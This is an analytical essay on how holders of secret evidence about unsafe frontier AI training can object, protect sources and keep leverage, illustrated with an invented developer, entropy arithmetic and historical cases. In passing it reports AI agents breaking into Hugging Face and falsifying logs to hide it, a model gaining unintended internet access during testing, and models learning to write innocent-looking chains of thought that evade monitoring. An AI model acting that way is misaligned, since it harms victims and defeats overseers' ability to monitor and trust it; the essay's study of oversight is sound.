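# Confidential evidence of unsafe frontier AI training: how to object without losing leverage or exposing sources

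## The problem: evidence that cannot be shown freely

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies train them, and most of what the public knows about that training comes from what the companies choose to publish. Occasionally someone else learns more, such as an employee who reads an internal memo or an intelligence service that watches a data centre. If their evidence suggests that the developer (the company or state project doing the training) is acting dangerously or breaking a rule, they usually have to show some of it for their objection to be effective. But as arms inspectors and whistleblowers know well, showing evidence can expose its source or the technique used to obtain it, and may leave the holder without further leverage over the developer.

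### An invented case

The following case is invented. Larkfield, a developer with offices in California and yearly revenue of $2 billion, is more than halfway through a very large training run. In its published safety framework, which sets out how it will test for serious dangers and guard against them, Larkfield promised to stop any run of this size at the halfway mark and carry out two tests. One checks whether the model tries to get past the limits on its access to other computers, and the other searches the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Larkfield skipped both. About 400 staff know that the run exists, 24 know its design, and 6 have read a memo in which the head of training admits that the tests never took place. A foreign intelligence service has measured the data centre's power use.

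A training run is a computation that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the training data or score highly on set tasks. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's run will take 5 × 10^26. If it uses 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it will last about 145 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, it will draw 140 megawatts.

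The foreign service can reverse this calculation by multiplying power by time and by the number of operations such chips perform per joule. If it misjudges the chips' efficiency by up to a factor of two, its estimate will fall between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. That is accurate enough to establish that someone is doing a great deal of computing, but not that all of it is training, since the same chips could be used to answer customers' queries. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations. Even a precise power reading would not show whether Larkfield ran its tests.

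The second of those tests is a form of chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read this text and check it for problems, such as a plan to cheat on a task. However, the written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour, and if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before.

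### Who may hold the evidence

An evidence holder is the person or body that has the secret evidence. At Larkfield, the most obvious holders are the six people who read the memo. An employee has a job to protect, and perhaps also the colleague who passed the document on. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The company told the Journal that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It did not identify the organisation or the information, so an outsider cannot tell whether the material concerned a danger.

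Employees can protest without evidence. A protest is a stated objection to conduct, made privately or publicly, to the party responsible or to others. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but it mentions no internal document or particular training run. Coxon exposed no source by speaking, but judging by AP's article, he also gave investigators no specific act to look into.

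An auditor, meaning any outside assessor the developer lets in, depends on the developer for future access. Auditors may also have their own mistakes to worry about. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that a Meta model had gained unintended internet access during a security evaluation and broken into another company's systems. The report attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, so what Irregular knew about the incident included its own error.

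Rival laboratories are awkward witnesses because they profit if the complaint succeeds and may have to explain how they learned of the problem. The closest recent example involves Amazon, which builds its own models and also sells computing to Anthropic. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) write in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw its models voluntarily, the administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic then removed public access to two models worldwide. The government lifted the controls fully on June 30. The complaint concerned a finished model, not a training run, but the episode shows that one company's private complaint about another can lead to government action.

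Victims of an incident have their own evidence, which doesn't depend on a leak. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report repeated in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A victim's server records can be strong evidence of what a model did, but publishing them can expose customers' data and security weaknesses that other attackers could use. The records also show little about how the developer trained the model.

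Finally, governments may hold any of these kinds of evidence, as well as what they collect by satellite or spying. The foreign intelligence service watching Larkfield might be glad to see the run stopped, but its priority is to keep watching, and it would not want to lose a method that works on twenty other data centres.

### Four kinds of wrong

Whoever holds the evidence has to decide which kind of wrong it shows. Prohibited training breaks a law, a licence or an agreement in force. Unsafe training creates serious danger or breaks the developer's own safety commitments, whether or not it is unlawful. A single run can be both. These two terms cover four wrongs: breach of an international agreement, breach of national law, breach of the developer's own published framework, and training that is lawful but dangerous.

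No international agreement in force appears to limit frontier training, though researchers such as Wasil and colleagues have worked out how states might verify one. After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Days earlier, 22 political leaders had called for common standards and for a UN body that might verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that neither the United States nor China signed. So the foreign service in the invented case can show that Larkfield's run is enormous, but no treaty prohibits a run of that size.

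National law offers a little more. The United States still has no federal statute that licenses frontier training. The main candidate, the FRONTIER Act, was a bill under revision at the end of November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It doesn't limit the size of a training run or require permission to start one. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that causes injury, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe,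 but it doesn't include skipping a test.

Larkfield's trouble under SB 53 comes from its own safety commitments. The law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so a company that breaks its commitments also breaks the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to devise their own safety practices and giving government the power to check them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

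The first prominent accusation of this sort came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's framework of May 2026 promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The company says it is confident that it complies. Whether or not the accusation is right, the Midas Project could make it by comparing public documents, without a leak. The six people at Larkfield cannot rely on public documents alone, because the proof that Larkfield broke its public promise is in a memo.

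They also have to get their dates right. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes a material change and a justification within 30 days, and lets it redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. If Larkfield had dropped the halfway tests from its framework a week before they were due, the same memo might record nothing unlawful. The statute also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and Larkfield's run passes that figure only after its first fifth. If the company had promised its tests for an earlier point, its lawyers could argue that there was no frontier model to test yet.

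Training may be dangerous without breaking any rule. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, which implies that the law does not already require this. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists internal monitoring of models during training and deployment as the first of the accord's four layers of control. But the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" do this, wording that Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises as impossible to enforce. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord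 on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. Missing that deadline would embarrass a company but would not break any law.

The kind of wrong determines what an objector must prove and who is obliged to listen. To show that Larkfield broke its framework, an employee needs the promise and the memo, but does not have to persuade anyone that the model is dangerous. California's Attorney General can then seek a penalty, which Forlini gives as up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05 per cent of Larkfield's revenue. If the complaint is only that the training is dangerous, the employee has to win a technical argument against the people who know the model best, before an audience with no duty to act. An employee's protection against retaliation can also depend on which kind of wrong they report. A breach of the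 framework is the easiest wrong to prove, but the proof depends on the memo, which is the document that the fewest people have read.

### A rule that outsiders cannot read

An objector may also be unable to find out what the rule is. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a system for reviewing frontier models before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). It also calls for a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, rather than a civilian body, decides which models count as "covered" (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Developers receive their own results only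 "as appropriate", and Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that they have little means of contesting a designation.

Officials finished the framework by August 1 and briefed a group of companies on August 4. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The administration did not publish the text. According to Nolan's partial account, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and developers may hand these over for up to 30 days before release. Her source said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The text was still confidential in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish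 the results of a review or even disclose whether one took place. Outsiders cannot rely on the government's own testing centre instead, because it has stopped publishing its research, as AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and a cyber benchmark may contain usable attack techniques. It is much harder to see why the rules on which models are reviewed, and when, should be secret too. On the reported terms, Larkfield's half-trained model would fall outside the framework, because officials want models as close to launch as possible. But the six people who have read the memo cannot check this. If the framework did require testing during training, they might hold proof of a broken undertaking without knowing it. Someone who did know could prove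 the breach only by disclosing the rule as well as the conduct, which could help identify the source because few companies were in the room when officials described it.

### Three aims that conflict

Suppose one of the six decides to act. She wants to convince people, protect the source of the evidence (herself, or the colleague who showed her the memo), and keep her leverage, meaning her power to change what Larkfield does through what she can still do or withhold.

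Showing the memo would make her credible, but it would also reveal to Larkfield that the leak came from one of six people. If she says only that the company is cutting corners on a large run, any of 400 people might have said it, and Larkfield can safely deny it. She could instead ask the head of training in private for the missing tests. She would keep her leverage for the moment, because she could still go to the Attorney General or the newspapers, but Larkfield would know that a reader of the memo is unhappy and would have time to rewrite its framework before anyone outside hears of the problem. If she publishes everything at once, people may well believe her, but she will have no more evidence to use as leverage if Larkfield continues the run.

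## Sources and methods: what each kind of evidence gives away

Secret evidence involves four separate secrets, and its holder can lose one and keep the rest. They are the source (the person or system the evidence came from), the method (the technique used to collect it), the content (what it shows about the developer), and the fact that somebody outside has found out. For the foreign service watching Larkfield, the source might be a sensor on a power line, the method a way of reading the grid from a distance, and the content the figure of 140 megawatts.

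The content of the evidence, its source, the method used to collect it, and the fact that someone has it can each leak separately. A technician who leaves the service might describe the sensor without ever having seen its readings. Larkfield's managers might see one of their engineers leaving a regulator's office without knowing what she said there. From a question about the missing tests, the head of training would learn only that somebody else knows about them. The public cares about the content, but a developer can often do more with the knowledge that someone has it.

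Governments sometimes try to disclose what they know without revealing how they know it. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which US export controls bar from China, and that the chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy complained about politicised trade without addressing the chips. Third parties find national intelligence hard to verify, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as a standing weakness. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips, so one possible independent check could soon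 disappear.

The official's silence may have protected less than it seems. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had relayed a story from unnamed sources about the smuggling route. According to that story, companies installed the chips in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, waited for inspectors to pass them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Because the story was public, DeepSeek could not easily tell whether Washington had learned of the smuggling from a spy, a satellite or The Information's report.

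### Seven kinds of evidence

The table takes the case of a developer that is hiding a training run, or hiding what it did during one.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How the developer could contest it | What publishing it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | A large data centre exists and is running | The site does other work, or another company rents it | The sharpness and timing of the images, and which features analysts look for |
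| Power use | Roughly how much computing the site can do | The chips are answering customers' queries | Access to utility records, or a device on the grid |
| Chip purchases | The developer owns enough hardware | It resold the chips, stored them or uses them for something else | A supplier, shipper, bank or customs office |
| Intercepted communications | What staff told each other about the run | The messages are forgeries, or lack their context | Which line or cipher is insecure |
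| Human sources | Plans, motives and omissions | The witness is mistaken, junior or resentful | The person, through what he or she knew |
| Internal documents | What the company recorded at the time | The document was a draft, or a later one replaced it | Who had access, and any marks on the copy |
| Logs and model behaviour seen by outsiders | What a model did | A user provoked it, or the logs are incomplete | The victim's systems, or the test questions |

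Large data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre of that capacity fits into 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hotel or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single test, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller ones.

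Larkfield's data centre is fourteen times over that limit, but a developer could split a run between sites to hide it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Twenty such clusters would hold Larkfield's 100,000 chips, and each would draw 7 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps data centres, concedes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it or how much, because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under deals that are sometimes secret.

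Power data is better for measuring a site than for identifying it. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 US cryptocurrency mines that Koopmanschap and Barten mention. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to disguise the training. The risk in publishing power data depends on how the holder got it. Wasil and colleagues mention stealing data from the grid and placing devices to measure power use. A monthly total might have come from a utility's billing department, but per-second readings would lead Larkfield to look for a device nearby.

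Purchase records cover more of the world's chips than photographs do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have roughly a million chips at most, which is still enough for ten runs of Larkfield's size at once. Purchase records also show only that a developer could have trained a model, not that it did.

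Occasionally a supplier knows much more. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* describes a letter in which the US congressman John Moolenaar cited Nvidia's internal documents from 2024 as evidence that it gave DeepSeek technical help. The letter also discussed how many chip-hours DeepSeek's training had needed. Larkfield's run will take about 350 million chip-hours. A supplier's engineer who knew that figure could calculate the size of the run from outside Larkfield by multiplying it by each chip's speed. If the figure leaked, Larkfield would have to suspect another company's staff as well as its own.

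Intercepted messages can show what people intended, which a photograph cannot. In May 1927, after police raided ARCOS, a Soviet trading company in London, the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin read deciphered Soviet telegrams to Parliament as proof of espionage. The Soviet representative, Rosengoltz, denied that he or anyone at the embassy had sent or received them, and accused Britain of acting as "prosecutor, judge, and jury", according to a contemporary newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Meanwhile, his government changed its ciphers, which is why the University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication of the telegrams counter-productive. A developer today could likewise dispute a leaked message in public while moving its staff to another messaging system.

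Some facts leave hardly any physical trace, and some, such as Larkfield's skipped tests, leave none. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, find that satellites and spying can show another state's investment in chips and power in broad terms, but cannot reliably reveal its computations in detail. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developing about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

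The holder needs people or their documents to establish facts like these. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to check claims about models, working practices and chip production. Baker and colleagues are more guarded, noting that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A memo is harder to dismiss than a witness, and researchers tend to write things down, but a copy also carries information about whoever made it.

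Outsiders can sometimes learn about training from the finished model. The US official in the DeepSeek case said the company had probably relied on distillation, a technique that transfers abilities from another developer's model to a new one. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that a developer's declared research does not explain. The developer might answer that it had tuned the model well. If the model is publicly available, anyone can repeat the test, so publishing the result endangers no one. Publishing the questions, however, would let the developer train for them.

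### Counting the people who could have known

Suppose Larkfield hears of a leak and knows only that the source was one of the 400 people aware of the run. If all 400 are equally likely, Larkfield's uncertainty is log2(400), or 8.6 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the pool in half removes one bit.

Each published detail narrows the possible sources to the people who could have supplied it. Only 24 of the 400 possible sources know the run's design, so mentioning it removes log2(400/24), or 4.1 bits, of uncertainty about who the source is. If the memo's six readers are all among those 24, quoting the memo removes 2 more bits. That leaves 2.6 bits, or a one-in-six chance for each reader of being the source. If only two of the memo's readers knew the design, publishing both details would leave those two.

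Details about the source are as dangerous as details about the training run. Suppose a newspaper describes its source as someone in the California office who attended a safety meeting in March and joined Larkfield within the past year. Of the 400, half work in California, an eighth attended the meeting and a tenth joined that recently. If the three facts are independent, only two or three people fit the description, even though the newspaper has not quoted the memo. In practice, such facts are rarely independent (new staff may have to attend safety meetings, for example), so the true pool could be larger or smaller.

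States face the same problem. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a treaty that would have developers report how they use their chips. He warns that even a narrow report could reveal a developer's schedule if a rival combined it with power data, satellite images, hiring and chip shipments. The rival can also store the report and reanalyse it years later with better tools, so nobody can be sure at release that a detail is harmless.

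Equal odds are usually too optimistic. Suppose that one of the six had already asked the head of training about the tests, and that Larkfield therefore thinks her ten times as likely to have leaked as each of the others. Larkfield would then put the probability that she is the source at 10/15, or 67 per cent, compared with 17 per cent under equal odds. Its uncertainty, calculated as −Σ p log2 p, where p is each person's probability, falls from 2.6 bits to 1.7. She would face this suspicion whether or not she was the source, so an employer that dismisses people on suspicion may dismiss someone who only objected openly while the leaker stays.

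A real investigation followed almost exactly this path. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a secret intelligence report to a news outlet. The outlet gave the agency a copy when asking for comment. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) describes how the report was traced to her. The pages seemed creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Six people had printed it, and an audit found e-mail contact with the outlet for only one of them, Winner. She confessed on June 3, two days after the agency notified the FBI.

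Much of the criticism at the time was about the outlet's handling of its copy and the tiny dots the printer had left on the pages. Fortune (2017) judged that the traces Winner left on her work computers gave away far more than the dots did. If the outlet had kept the pages to itself, the agency would not have seen the creases, but it would still have had a list of everyone who had opened the report and a record of Winner's e-mails. The six people who read Larkfield's memo are in a similar position if the company keeps such logs, because careful publication can do little about records that already exist.

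### Burning a source without naming anyone

A source is burned when it stops yielding information because the observed party has either identified it or changed its own behaviour. A change in behaviour can burn a source whose identity is still secret. If Larkfield learns that outsiders know its power use, it can generate its own electricity on site, which defeats both a bribed clerk and a hidden sensor, without needing to know which was used. Other developers may copy the precaution, and the foreign service would then lose its view of the other twenty data centres too.

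The standard example is a US protest to India over an expected nuclear test. A declassified State Department telegram of 10 December 1995, held at the National Security Archive, discusses American fears of such a test. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, flew back to Delhi to protest. Rediff quotes Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, as saying that Wisner had permission to show one photograph to the prime minister's principal secretary. Clark (2021) writes that when the Indians wanted to know why Washington expected a test, Wisner showed them satellite imagery of vehicles and equipment moving at the Pokhran test site. India suspended its preparations.

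India already knew that satellites passed overhead, but the picture also showed it which movements American analysts found suspicious. According to Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, India concealed the work at the site much better for its May 1998 tests, and American agencies had no advance knowledge of them.

The photograph was not the only reason the United States missed the preparations for the 1998 tests. India had also learned from earlier episodes other than the one in 1995, and Business Standard adds that satellite images taken before the 1998 tests could have given a warning if analysts had studied them in time. The Associated Press (1998) also blamed overworked analysts, a shortage of human sources and a failure to heed clear warnings. So it's hard to tell how much harm revealing that one picture did. In return, the United States got a delay of 29 months,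 which it might reasonably have thought worth the harm.

Retaliation is a different kind of loss from a burned source. It harms a person, such as one of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, and a court can sometimes award that person damages or a job. Burning a source harms whoever would have relied on it next time, and a court can't undo what India learned from a photograph. Either loss can happen without the other. If Larkfield sacks the woman who leaked the memo, the memo is still as strong as evidence. If the company keeps her but the head of training stops putting such admissions in writing, nobody has suffered retaliation, but the next employee who wants to object will have nothing to show. A foreign intelligence service will mind losing the source most, while an employee with a mortgage will probably worry more about retaliation.

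### Is technical evidence safer to publish?

Publishing a satellite image is unlikely to put anyone's job at risk, which is a reason for holders of evidence to favor measurements over accounts from people. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the satellite company SatVu recently photographed the heat from a 700-megawatt computing site in enough detail to show where it was escaping. The image came from a commercial satellite, so it exposed no secret method, and the mine's owners cannot run their machines without producing heat. Epoch AI's maps are safe to publish for much the same reasons. Its *Methodology* describes combining news, building permits, company disclosures and commercial satellite images. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the huge chillers on such sites are hard to hide, and developers still have to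 cool their chips even if they know how the maps are made.

But the telegrams of 1927 were technical evidence too, and publishing them ended Britain's ability to read Soviet diplomatic messages, although no informer was involved. The American U-2 photographs of Cuba in 1962 didn't come from an informer either, and officials still had to weigh what showing them would reveal. The telegrams differ from a data centre's heat because a government can replace a cipher fairly easily, whereas a data centre can't do without cooling. Evidence is therefore safe to publish when the observed party already knows about the method or can't practically defeat it.

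Human evidence can pass the same test. If all 400 people on Larkfield's run knew about the skipped tests, any of them could describe the omission anonymously, and the company would still have its full 8.6 bits of uncertainty about the source. Larkfield could not stop the leak without hiding the state of the project from the people working on it. But only six people know, and the evidence that is safest to publish does not cover what they read.

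## Leverage: what gives an objection force, and when disclosure uses it up

The woman at Larkfield has not shown the memo to anyone yet, and what she might do with it gives her some leverage over the company. Good evidence alone does not provide leverage, since even a perfect copy of the memo would give her none if every newspaper had already printed it.

Her unused threat to disclose is one part of her leverage. Continued access is another, because someone who still works at Larkfield can find out whether it really ran the tests it promised. She also needs Larkfield to believe that she has the evidence and would use it. Colleagues who object with her add to her leverage, since a company can replace one engineer more easily than twenty. Finally, a third party with the power to punish Larkfield, such as California's Attorney General, can make disclosure more damaging to the company than bad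 press alone.

An employee can lose much of this leverage in an afternoon. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set their chats with an outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a guard took his badge and walked him out. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the firings, but the three can no longer see what OpenAI is training.

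Some holders of evidence can make credible threats more easily than others. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Sartori's argument that states' threats are more credible because states need to maintain a reputation in bargaining. A watchdog or an intelligence service may deal with the same developers for years, so it also has a reputation to protect, whereas most employees will make such a threat at most once in their careers.

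### Leverage and blackmail

Threatening to reveal a secret unless its owner obeys sounds like blackmail. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) treats both blackmail and deterrence as the use of threats to influence someone else's choices. In that broad sense, the woman would be blackmailing Larkfield if she told the head of training that she would go to the Attorney General unless the tests were run.

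Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, she demands that Larkfield correct the wrong her evidence shows, for the benefit of anyone the model might endanger. If she asked for $1 million instead, Larkfield could pay her and carry on training.

Real demands may have mixed motives. She might ask for the tests and a promotion. A rival laboratory that told Larkfield to pause would be making the right demand partly for profit, and a foreign government might want a copy of the model. Even an unselfish demand is awkward, because her silence afterwards would help Larkfield hide a past breach. A court might judge these demands differently, so she should see a lawyer before threatening anybody. Asking for money would probably weaken her position anyway, since Larkfield could publish the request to discredit her.

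### A simple model of the threat

Ellsberg represents a threat as a game in which the target can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept the result. The version here is simpler, and its numbers are illustrative. Larkfield gains b by continuing the run unchanged but would lose L if the holder disclosed the evidence. It believes with probability c that the holder will disclose if it continues. Continuing is worth b − cL on average and stopping is worth nothing, so Larkfield stops only if cL exceeds b.

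Suppose b is 10 and L is 30. If c is 0.2, Larkfield expects to lose 6 from disclosure, so it carries on. If c is 0.5, it expects to lose 15, so it stops, even though the evidence is the same. The threat works once c exceeds b/L, which is one-third here.

Ellsberg explains weak threats by noting that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too. Let k be what the holder would lose by disclosing, which might include her salary, her legal fees and her friendships at work. Suppose she will disclose only if doing so matters to her more than k, and that Larkfield doesn't know how much it matters to her and thinks any value from 0 to 20 equally likely. Then c equals 1 − k/20. If she would lose 16 by disclosing, c is 0.2 and her threat fails. If a law against retaliation cuts her loss to 10, c rises to 0.5 and Larkfield stops without her disclosing anything.

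OpenAI's dismissals may have had the opposite effect. The three researchers wrote to the company's leadership that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI replied that it had not fired them for raising concerns and that it encourages internal debate. Whatever OpenAI intended, if the remaining staff expect a higher k, their managers have less reason to fear the next private warning.

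Protection also makes it easier for her to disclose after Larkfield has given in. Let d be the probability that she discloses even if the company stops. Stopping then saves Larkfield only (c − d)L. With c at 0.5 and d at 0.2, the saving is 9, which is less than b, so Larkfield continues. For Larkfield to stop, it has to believe her promise of silence as well as her threat.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A whistleblower who seemed irrational would lose credibility with everyone else she needs to convince, but she could bind herself by leaving the memo with a lawyer, who would send it to the Attorney General on a fixed date unless the tests had taken place. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*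 supplies some theory for such arrangements by identifying cases in which parties can cooperate fully if they reveal information conditionally, but not if they reveal it unconditionally. It assumes that they have a reliable commitment device, and a lawyer holding a memo is only a rough substitute.

Her threat can work even if disclosure would hurt her more than it would hurt Larkfield. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* argues that the threatener's own losses need not matter much if the target believes the threat. Slantchev's *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence* (2014) sets out to disprove the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. L has to be large compared with b, but it does not have to be larger than k.

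She can also make up for weak credibility by asking for less. The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* illustrates Ellsberg's theory with a bank robber. A frightened teller hands over some cash, but refuses when the robber notices more money and demands that too. The teller would now have to give up more, but believes the threat no more than before. Suppose Larkfield would lose 4 by running the missing tests and 10 by abandoning the run. She could get the tests even at a c of 0.2, since Larkfield would lose 6 on average by refusing.

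### Does disclosure spend leverage?

Suppose the threat fails and she considers publishing the memo. The argument for holding back has four premises:

1. Her leverage over Larkfield consists of her threat to disclose.
2. A threat gives Larkfield a reason to stop only while stopping can still spare it some cost.
3. Disclosure costs Larkfield L once, and stopping afterwards recovers none of it.
4. She has nothing further to disclose, and nobody else will act on what she has published.

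Once she has published, Larkfield has no more reason to stop than it had before she read the memo, because it has lost 30 whatever it does next and still gains 10 by continuing. This also suggests why Larkfield may doubt that she will publish. If publishing cannot stop the run, a holder who cares only about stopping it has no reason to incur k, and Larkfield can work that out.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and some cases fit them. A company loses the same amount from a single embarrassing news story, or from a fine it cannot get back, whether or not it then stops. But the premise about a one-off cost fails if the penalty lasts until the developer stops. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could work this way because the government was able to lift them. Larkfield's run takes 145 days and is past halfway, which leaves about ten weeks. If customers stay away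 until the tests take place, at a cost of 1.5 a week, continuing will cost Larkfield 15 and gain it 10. With only four weeks left, the same boycott would cost 6, less than the gain, and Larkfield would continue.

The argument also fails if she has held something back. Suppose she first publishes evidence that causes Larkfield a loss of 12 and keeps evidence that would cause a further loss of 18. Larkfield has now seen her carry out a threat. If that raises c from 0.2 to 0.6, the remaining evidence threatens an expected loss of 10.8, which is just enough, compared with only 6 for the original threat to publish everything. If Larkfield has already sacked her, she also has less to lose by publishing the rest, though she can't collect more evidence.

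Disclosure may also bring in an enforcer, who can keep threatening action after she has no evidence left to disclose. How much this helps depends on the enforcer's powers. The penalty under SB 53 would hardly deter a company with Larkfield's revenue. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Under that draft, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again, so Larkfield could treat it as a temporary delay.

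Publishing also informs the 394 people working on the training run who have never seen the memo. Some of them may object once they know, which would create collective pressure that her private threat did not.

### What a burned source would have supplied later

A foreign service that publishes its power readings risks losing its leverage over Larkfield and its ability to monitor twenty other data centres. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) offers a way to value that loss. It adapts a model from Axelrod's *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) to secret means of breaking into computers, which may stop working once an attacker has used them. Its definition of these means includes an insider.

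In their model, the holder knows this year's stakes, s, but only the likelihood of future ones. Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource survives if the holder uses it, and persistence, P, is the probability that it survives if the holder waits. V is the resource's value, and w discounts next year's value, typically to 0.9 of this year's. Using the resource now yields s + wSV, while waiting yields wPV. The holder should therefore use it when s is greater than w(P − S)V, the future value lost by using it now.

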